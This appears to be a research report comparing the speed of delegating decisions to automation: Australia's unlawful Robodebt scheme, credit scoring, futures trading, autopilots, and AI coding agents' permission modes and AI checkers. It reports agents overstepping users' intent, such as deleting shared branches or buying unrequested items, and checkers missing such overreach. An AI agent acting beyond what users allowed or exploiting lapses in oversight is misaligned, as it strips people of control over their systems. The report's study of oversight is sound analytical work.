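In its May 2015 budget, the government counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from this one. The proposal that went to cabinet assumed 866,857 reviews in the first three financial years and gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. Officers doing 20,000 reviews a year would have needed 43 years to finish them. Restoring the old checks would therefore have meant giving up savings already in the budget.

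The law should have slowed the scheme down. In November 2014 advisers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law required earnings to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. Morrison agreed on 20 February 2015 that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on any legal changes it needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that it required no legislation.

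The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging. The causes it listed for his conduct included a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" and a superior's pressure to deliver within the early cost predictions. The savings target seems to have discouraged officials from asking questions whose answers might have stopped the scheme. The commission cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct, partly because ministers had to rely on their departments' advice. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in the social services budget submission.

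Central control also made the handover fast. One cabinet decision covered all of Australia, and welfare recipients could not switch to another provider. In the United States, each large bank chose when to adopt credit scoring and whether scores would determine lending decisions.

The department also had little financial reason to look for errors. A false debt counted as a saving until someone disproved it, whereas a bank loses interest when it refuses a good borrower. The debts were hard to disprove because the reviews went back about five years, the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department had also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. If people did not pay, the department could deduct money from their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

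### Why correction took three years

Complaints rose soon after the full launch. The Ombudsman received 331 about the system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. That is few compared with the 20,000 letters sent each week, but many people did not know that their debt was wrong or how to complain. By January 2017 the media were reporting on false debts, families who had received demands at Christmas, and a young man's suicide.

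The department paused the system that month and repaired parts of it. It added the phone number to the letters, sent initial letters by registered post and had staff assess more of the complicated cases. As with the trading limits that followed the flash crash, the first response was to add safeguards and keep the automation, and the department continued to use averaging.

In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available". The report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019)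 praised "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations, seven months before the government gave up averaging.

The scheme also continued after recipients won individual cases. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, found averaging unlawful, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The department corrected the cases it lost but did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not rely on them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

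Two recipients then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero to try to avoid a ruling. Its lawyers also suggested seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that Amato's debt had no valid basis. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

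The reversal came almost three years after the problems became public and five years after the first legal warning. A court could force the department to defend its method, which neither the complaints nor the Ombudsman's report had done. The government stopped treating averaging as sufficient proof of a debt but continued data matching.

### Refunds and findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off another A$1.751 billion. That total, about A$2.5 billion, is more than the original package was supposed to save, although the government had meanwhile extended the scheme to more years. In November 2020 the government also settled a class action, with about A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers for the class members sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to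 pay another A$475 million. A year later it was preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and welfare income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. Investigators have differed on how far dishonesty explains it. In 2021 Justice Murphy, who judged the class action, described a "massive failure of public administration" but thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. By March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, with much more evidence, had found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct and had cleared the other four people it investigated. Both accounts could be right, since the two officials' deceptions would have mattered much less if others had insisted on independent legal advice.

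### Automated decisions since Robodebt

Australian law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make social security decisions. The debts were unlawful because the evidence behind them was inadequate, and they would still have been unlawful if a person had signed each notice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) nevertheless recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review and published algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

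The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make wholly or largely by computer. Such a rule would have made the department disclose that software was raising debts, but would not have required anyone to check the debts.

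Robodebt has made some automated or mass mailings politically risky. In November 2026 the Treasurer confirmed a pause in tax office letters about employers' unpaid retirement contributions after reports compared them to the scheme (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). But the government has not abandoned automated welfare decisions. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy. It said it was changing the software and improving staff training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

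## AI coding agents and the approval prompt

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent can remove the approval step with a keystroke and restore it just as fast, whereas in Australia one cabinet decision removed it for the whole country. The companies that sell these agents can log what happens at each request for approval, which makes this the best-measured handover of decisions to AI agents so far. Most of the data come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping.

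In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The second survey was smaller. Both measure only adoption, not how much an agent may do by itself, which depends on a permission setting.

### What the permission setting controls

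A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that runs on the programmer's computer. The programmer types a request, such as "fix the failing login test", and the model proposes an action, such as running the test. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or the model outputs a question for the programmer. Because every action passes through the program, the program can hold any action until the programmer approves it.

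Claude Code has several permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. These four matter most here:

| Mode | What happens without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, but not most edits, commands or network access |
| Accept edits | Also changes to files in the project folder |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second AI model checking the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

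Suppose the agent fixes the login test in 20 actions: it reads 12 files, edits 3, runs the test 4 times and downloads a software library. In manual mode the programmer approves the eight edits, test runs and downloads, so the delegated share is 60%. It is 75% if the programmer accepts edits automatically and 100% with permissions bypassed. But reading a file is rarely a decision anyone cares about. If we count only the other eight actions, the shares are 0%, 38% and 100%, in the same order.

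Programmers can also create standing rules, for example by choosing "don't ask again" for a kind of command. In a plan mode, the agent investigates the problem and writes a plan, but changes nothing until the programmer approves the plan.

The logs record which mode a session was in but not whether the programmer was watching, so they don't show which actions were supervised.

### Experience and calendar time

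Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default then, so users had to change a setting to get automatic approval.

The two figures describe users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that the share doubled over time. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out, someone had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may never reach 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks users build up trust gradually, which is plausible, but some of the difference could come from who keeps using the product.

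Even if every user becomes more trusting, the overall share of sessions in which everything is approved automatically may not rise. Suppose newcomers approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall share is 30%. If newcomers come to account for three quarters, it falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. This could have happened with Claude Code, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. A 10-to-90 time calculated from the 20% and 40% figures would therefore be meaningless.

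The study also tracked the length of turns over calendar time. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed near 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so the growth came from a very small number of unusually long turns. These became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because of the newcomers, or because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

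Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That would fit the idea that how much autonomy to give a model is a choice separate from its capability. But turn length is a poor measure of delegation. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a turn can run long because the agent is waiting.

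*AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics company Jellyfish, gives examples of such waiting from its customers' Claude Code data from spring 2026. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another merely checked something every ten minutes. The median turn lasted about a minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, twice Anthropic's January figure. But Jellyfish studied a different group of users and defined a turn differently, so the gap is not evidence of another doubling.

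Anthropic's staff are a more stable group than its customers, so their behavior is a better sign of change over time. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, or because it made fewer mistakes.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which would be a move from approval required to supervised action. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. However, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because the agent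 was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many interruptions were therefore about getting the work done, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone would have noticed a dangerous command.

### Approving by habit

In August 2026, when it was about to change Claude Code's default, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

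People can read every request and still approve nearly all of them. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a programmer who studies each one will approve 98% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. The difference suggests that users are inattentive to the requests, but there are other possible reasons for it. Rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for changes (the button is labeled "No, keep planning"), and a plan in plain English is easier to disagree with than a line of code.

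Surveys by university researchers, which cover several companies' agents, have found similar results. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

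Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to another computer may leave no trace in the code.

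Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The autonomy that developers reported granting also varied far more from person to person than between activities such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities explained about 2%.

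Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Anthropic paid for a direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

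| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the person and the checker to approve each command would have stopped 943, only six more than the checker alone. People also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Airline pilots' monitoring shows a similar decline.

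The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The project was not theirs, nothing they valued was at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Real users might well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to stop more than six times as many as the testers did to match the checker. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result means little without the false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

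### Rules that remove the prompt

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that were hardly narrower, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent write and run a Python program that does almost anything. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly every user with a standing rule had one of these broad ones.

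The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Near the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that pace means a rise from 10% to 90% takes about two years. However, this is a share of users, and one rule may cover a few commands or most of them.

A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, so the agent's actions took effect without anyone approving them. This is the figure closest to a delegated share. Comparing it with the 20% and 40% in the February study wouldn't show a trend, because users can also turn on automatic approval after a session starts.

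Users' stated limits are much stricter than these settings. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let one act with full administrator rights. Some may enforce those limits in other ways, such as by running the agent on an isolated machine. But a programmer who turns off the checks to avoid trivial questions also misses the important ones.

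*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. We can't calculate from these reports how much riskier automatic approval is, because we don't know how often people use each setting when nothing goes wrong.

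### A second machine as the approver

Auto mode keeps the approval step but gives it to another AI model. According to Anthropic, actions that only read files go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can undo later. The model checks nearly everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

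The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The checker should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

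Anthropic tested the whole process on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic calls the checker a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people read requests that carefully.

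OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't reach the internet, and asks permission to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

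| | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Go to a person | 720 | 3 |
| Settled by the second agent | 0 | 717 |

The second agent approved 713 of the 720 requests. It refused seven, and Codex found another way in four of those cases, leaving three for the user. Delegation rose only from 92.8% to 99.97% of all actions, but from zero to 99.6% of requests to leave the sandbox. The share of requests is the better measure here because OpenAI had reserved those decisions for people.

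By 30 April, about a week after the public release, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. Their share of all sessions may have been lower, because long unattended sessions use more tokens than short ones. OpenAI's employees are also not typical customers.

OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's permissions stay the same, but the user has still delegated the decision, because no person approves each action before it runs. The closest precedent is the automatic limits on trading orders. But a trading limit is a fixed number, while an AI checker interprets what the user meant and can get it wrong. A flaw in a checker also affects every customer at once, as a mistaken rule in Loan Prospector could, whereas programmers' lapses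 of attention happen at different times and places.

### The default change of August 2026

Auto mode went from preview to default in less than five months. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March as a preview for customers on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic added the Pro plan in May, and in June it let customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services turn auto mode on. The feature became available to all users on 10 July.

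On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to choose it, so that their administrators had time to review the change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records auto mode as the default on three plans on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. Sessions still start in manual mode in two cases: when an organization uses the settings for American health-privacy law, and when another program runs Claude Code without a person present.

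The change also spread beyond programming. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans. Enterprise customers would follow after Anthropic notified their administrators. The vast majority of Claude Cowork use comes from outside engineering teams, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. Cowork is an agent for office tasks.

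Like Microsoft's change to its security software, this one affected only people who had never picked a setting. Anyone who had chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Some of the people who had stayed in manual mode presumably wanted to approve each action, and others had never opened the settings. Both groups counted as requiring approval before August and as delegating afterwards, unless they switched back.

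The effect of the change depended on how someone had worked before. For users who clicked "yes" to nearly everything, the same actions now run without the click, but with a check that catches more of the dangerous ones. Users who had turned off all checks and accept the switch to auto mode delegate about as much as before and gain some protection. Only users who read the prompts carefully clearly lose a safeguard, and they can restore it by pressing two keys. The share of decisions delegated can therefore rise while accidents fall, as also seems to have happened with airliner autopilots.

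Anthropic offers some evidence of this from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, for example, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

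The company also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but those who adopted it before it became the default were probably keener users anyway. All these figures predate the change in default, so they don't show how many people have since gone back to manual approval, which would be the best test of whether users wanted the new default or merely accepted it.

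According to its documentation, Anthropic may also turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case sessions start in manual mode.

### Agents outside software

Programmers may be a poor guide to how quickly other people will come to trust agents. They understand commands better than most people, they can test what an agent produces, and they usually keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could make trust grow more slowly.

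Its February study also covered agents that other companies had built on Claude. In a sample of nearly a million actions, software engineering accounted for almost 50%, and no other field for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. Being involved in an action is also a much looser standard than approving it. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. The sample is a single snapshot, so it doesn't show how fast any of this is changing.

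*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested how well people outside the software industry supervise an agent. The 113 participants oversaw a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

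| How the assistant asked for permission | Overreaching requests that people approved |
|---|---|
| It asked about all 18 actions | 40% |
| A model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the person | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance, and it asked where they said "ask" | 67% |

These people refused far more than Anthropic's paid testers did. They saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Some of the out-of-bounds actions were also harmless enough that approving them was reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, people who had to decide on every action approved about 32% of the out-of-bounds ones.

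The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who still approved nearly half of them. A model that only decides what to ask about can therefore stop an overreaching action only if the person rejects it. Claude Code's checker instead blocks the action on its own and asks the user only if the agent gets stuck.

People in the third group could have chosen "never" in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including the group that allowed the most overreach. Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random, and no real money or messages were at stake.

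## How the speeds compare, and what explains the differences

Coding agents appear to be spreading faster than any of the older systems did. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming software, estimates that 18% of professional developers worldwide used Claude Code at work in January 2026, and 39% in May to July. At that pace, use would rise from 10% to 90% in less than two years. Automated trading in agricultural futures was on course to take about 30 years to make the same rise. But the coding figures count people who use a product, while the trading figures count contracts that software traded, so the gap does not show that programmers trust machines more than grain traders do.

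### The rates side by side

Some of the delegation rows in this table count the users or organizations that delegate instead of the decisions themselves.

| Measures | System or decision | Share of what | Dates | Share | 10-to-90 time | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Small-business credit scores | 95 large US banking organizations | End of 1994 to mid-1997 | 9% to 58% | 4 years | Most lending decisions |
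| Adoption | Credit scores for business loans | 299 US community banks | 1994 to 2005 | 6% to 46% | 19 years | Nearly all lending decisions |
| Adoption | Mortgage underwriting software | Fannie Mae's purchases; Freddie Mac's purchases | 1997 to 2000 | 9% to 56%; 22% to 56% | 4 years; 5 years | Refusals and doubtful files |
| Adoption | AI in security teams | Organizations surveyed | 2025 to 2026 | 50% to 78% | 3.5 years | Approval of most actions |
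| Adoption | Claude Code | Professional developers | January to mid-2026 | 18% to 39% | 1.7 years | Depends on the permission mode |
| Delegation | Steering an airliner | Flight time | 1978–80 | 56% (727), 92% (747) | No series | Take-off and nearly every landing |
| Delegation | Placing futures orders | Contracts traded | 2014–16 to 2016–18 | Metals 54% to 68%; agriculture 49% to 56%; interest rates 67% to 71% | 15 years; 31 years; 43 years | Strategy and risk limits |
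| Delegation | Fully automated response to intrusions | Organizations surveyed | 2024 to 2025 | 16% to 13% | No measurable growth | Approval of disruptive actions |
| Delegation | Raising welfare debts from averaged income | People who had gone through the online system | September 2016 to January 2017 | 0% to about 76% | A single step, later reversed | Cases the software could not process |
| Delegation | Running some commands under a standing rule | Active command-line users of Claude Code | June 2026 | 49.5%, rising about 1 point a week | 2 years | Commands outside the rule |

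The bank figure is an example of the conversion. In Akhavein and colleagues' data, nine large banks had started scoring small-business loans by the end of 1994 and 86 had not, so the odds were 9/86, or 0.105. By mid-1997, 55 had started and 40 had not, so the odds were 55/40, or 1.375, about 13 times as high. The growth rate is therefore ln(13.1)/2.5, or 1.03 a year, and the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/1.03, or 4.3 years.

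For metals futures, the odds rose from 54.1/45.9 to 67.6/32.4, a factor of 1.77, in the two years between the midpoints of the periods. That gives a growth rate of 0.286 per year and a 10-to-90 time of 15 years.

The speed for standing rules in Claude Code has to be calculated differently, because Anthropic published the share at one date and its weekly gain instead of the shares at two dates. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a share p grows at a rate of r × p × (1 − p) a year. A gain of one percentage point a week is 0.52 a year. With p at 0.495, r is 0.52/(0.495 × 0.505), or 2.08, which gives a 10-to-90 time of 2.1 years.

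The mortgage figures assume a ceiling of 65%, and all the others assume 100%. This matters most for the groups that already had a high share. The 2012–14 figures from the CFTC, the American futures regulator, are rounded, but they allow a check over a longer period:

| Product group | 10-to-90 time from the change between 2014–16 and 2016–18 | From the change between 2012–14 and 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
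| Metals | 15 years | 21 years |
| Energy | 23 years | 22 years |
| Agriculture | 31 years | 25 years |
| Interest rates | 43 years | 42 years |
| Equity indices | 83 years | 55 years |
| Currencies | 71 years | 58 years |

Metals moved twice as fast as agriculture over two years but only slightly faster over four, so their lead may not mean much. The currency figures are probably an artefact of the assumed ceiling. Software already accounted for 84.4% of currency volume in 2016–18, and some traders will always have reason to place orders by hand. If the ceiling is 86%, the 10-to-90 time falls from 71 years to 12.

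### What the numbers count

The fast rows in the table mostly count users or organizations. The survey of large banks counted a bank in full even if it had scored only one loan, but a trader who automated one contract in a hundred would hardly affect the futures figures. The mortgage rows include loans that a human underwriter decided.

The automated share of trading volume can also rise without any trader changing methods, if manual traders leave or trade less. Haynes and Roberts report that the number of large-trader accounts fell by 32% in gold and 29% in silver between the two periods, while automated trading of metals was growing quickly. Some of those accounts may have belonged to manual traders. Among small traders, the automated share fell in many products.

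Two studies' estimates of the automated share of the same market can differ by more than that share changes in several years. A second study, announced in CFTC (2019), looked at how traders placed orders in 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018. According to Gizmodo, livestock was the only one of its eight markets with an automated share below 70%. Grain and oilseed were therefore at least 70% automated in that study, but Haynes and Roberts reported 55.2% for 2016–18. Using the lower figure as a starting point and the higher one as an end point would wrongly suggest rapid growth.

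Three rows have no rate. Nobody seems to have recorded autopilot use over time with the same method and aircraft, so the rough figure of 50 to 70 years for short routes is not comparable with the others. The fall in fully automated security response is small enough to be due to chance, and the Australian department switched in one step.

None of the shares measures how much is at stake in each decision. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, from what similar freelance jobs pay, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. A programmer could therefore have been giving the agent more valuable work each month without ever changing the permission settings.

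### Costly mistakes, and who pays for them

Seven cases are too few to decide between seven explanations, especially since adding a second explanation can make almost any of them fit. The cases can still show where an explanation fails in a case it should cover.

One popular explanation is that people delegate decisions quickly when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Security teams let software delete emails but not disconnect servers. Banks rely on scores to decide business loans mostly when the loans are below $50,000. Pilots are allowed to use the autopilot only when they are high enough to recover from a fault.

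The stakes of the work are a weaker explanation for how much autonomy developers give coding agents. Wu and colleagues found that 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy for testing and 51% for documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. This order makes sense, since a bad test usually does less damage than a security hole. But the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy, and mattered much less than who was doing the work.

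The idea does not fit three cases. Lenders let software approve mortgages within a few years of its release, even though a mortgage is usually much larger than $50,000. The house does secure the loan, however. Trading firms cannot take back a completed trade, yet automation kept growing after Knight Capital's loss. In Australia, false debts did serious harm, but the department still removed its officers from most decisions within months.

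Two of these exceptions make more sense given who bore the consequences of a mistake. Freddie Mac took over the risk on a mortgage that its software accepted, and welfare recipients suffered from the department's errors. A security team that isolates the wrong machine has to answer to its own colleagues, which may be why it keeps the approval step. Large banks carried their own losses on business loans, and most used the score without automating the decision.

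Whether an organization can pass its losses to someone else is a poor guide to how fast it will hand over decisions. Trading firms carry their own losses, pilots are on board the aircraft they let the autopilot fly, and programmers usually have to repair what their agents break, yet all of them delegated a great deal. Passing losses to someone else does help explain why a bad handover goes ahead and why it continues after the mistakes become known.

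### How soon people see the results

People may trust a system sooner if they find out quickly whether it was right. Programmers and traders both delegated heavily. Programmers can see within seconds whether a test passes, and traders see each price immediately.

The credit cases contradict this. A business loan or a mortgage can take years to go bad, yet large banks and mortgage lenders adopted their systems in about four or five years on the 10-to-90 measure. They could move that quickly because they had records of old loans. Freddie Mac could test its scorecard on loans whose outcomes it already knew instead of waiting for new defaults.

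Security teams, by contrast, usually hear a complaint within minutes if software disconnects the wrong computer, yet their use of full automation has not measurably grown. Pilots also see at once if the autopilot strays off course, yet crews on short flights still flew by hand much of the time in the late 1970s. The Australian department made the fastest change even though it had the worst feedback of all.

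Feedback helps explain how long failures lasted. The flash crash and Knight's losses were over within an hour, while the Australian scheme continued for almost three years after its problems became public, partly because many people did not know their debt was wrong.

Experience can also make people less careful before it makes them better informed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which agents deserved approval. The reviews also arrived later, which suggests a growing backlog more than hasty reading. All these decisions still count as requiring approval, so the delegated share would not reflect any decline in scrutiny.

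### Races and backlogs

Competition on speed explains why automated trading reached a higher level in currencies than in dairy or lumber. It does not explain how fast the automated share grew, since futures have some of the longest times in the table. The likely reason is that the firms for which milliseconds mattered had mostly automated before the CFTC's series begins in 2012, so the series covers the slower conversion of everyone else.

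In other fields, competition over speed has done less to make organizations hand over decisions. Security teams compete with fast attackers, but most still want to approve disruptive actions. Mortgage lenders gained customers mainly by accepting people other lenders refused, although banks such as Barnett benefited from answering business borrowers sooner. Airlines gained little speed from the autopilot, and the Australian department had no competitor. Programmers want to finish sooner, but they can still complete a task after a ten-second delay that could make a trader miss a trade.

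Heavy workloads are an explanation that fits more of the cases. Refinancing booms helped start and then spread automated mortgage underwriting. The Australian department and the banks that made small business loans also had more files than they could afford to have staff examine closely. Coding agents create their own backlog of permission requests, because an agent that works quickly asks often.

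In futures, trading volume and the automated share rose together in some contracts but not in others. Total volume grew by 52% in silver, 36% in crude oil and 23% in live cattle as their automated shares rose sharply. But volume fell in E-mini S&P 500 futures while the automated share rose, and it rose in the NASDAQ 100 contract while the share fell. Automated firms also make trades that nobody would make by hand, so automation may have caused some of the growth in volume.

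A surge in work does not explain the adoption of autopilots, because there was no such surge on the flight deck beforehand. It only partly explains what security teams do. They let filters handle large volumes of spam, but an increase in alerts does not lead them to let software isolate servers.

### Rules and default settings

Regulation has slowed automation in some cases and sped it up in others. Aviation rules keep two pilots in the cockpit and set minimum heights for using the autopilot, but the rules on vertical spacing led airlines to require its use in cruise. American law encouraged lenders to use consistent formulas, and the stock market rules that took effect in 2007 put manual trading at a disadvantage.

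The strict rules that the CFTC proposed in 2015 seem to have had little effect on futures trading. Automated trading grew in every major product group while the proposal was pending, at least until the data end in October 2018. In Australia, the law should have prevented the department from raising debts on averaged income alone, but it had no practical effect until recipients went to court. Regulators have mostly not set rules for when a person must approve an action, either for security teams or for coding agents, yet the handover has stalled in security and is very fast in coding.

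Default settings affect how fast organizations hand over decisions only where a vendor chooses the default for many customers, as Microsoft did in its security software and Anthropic does in Claude Code. In Robodebt, the department similarly treated a person's failure to reply as acceptance of the tax office's figure. Banks and trading firms mostly set their own rules, so defaults explain little about how fast they automated.

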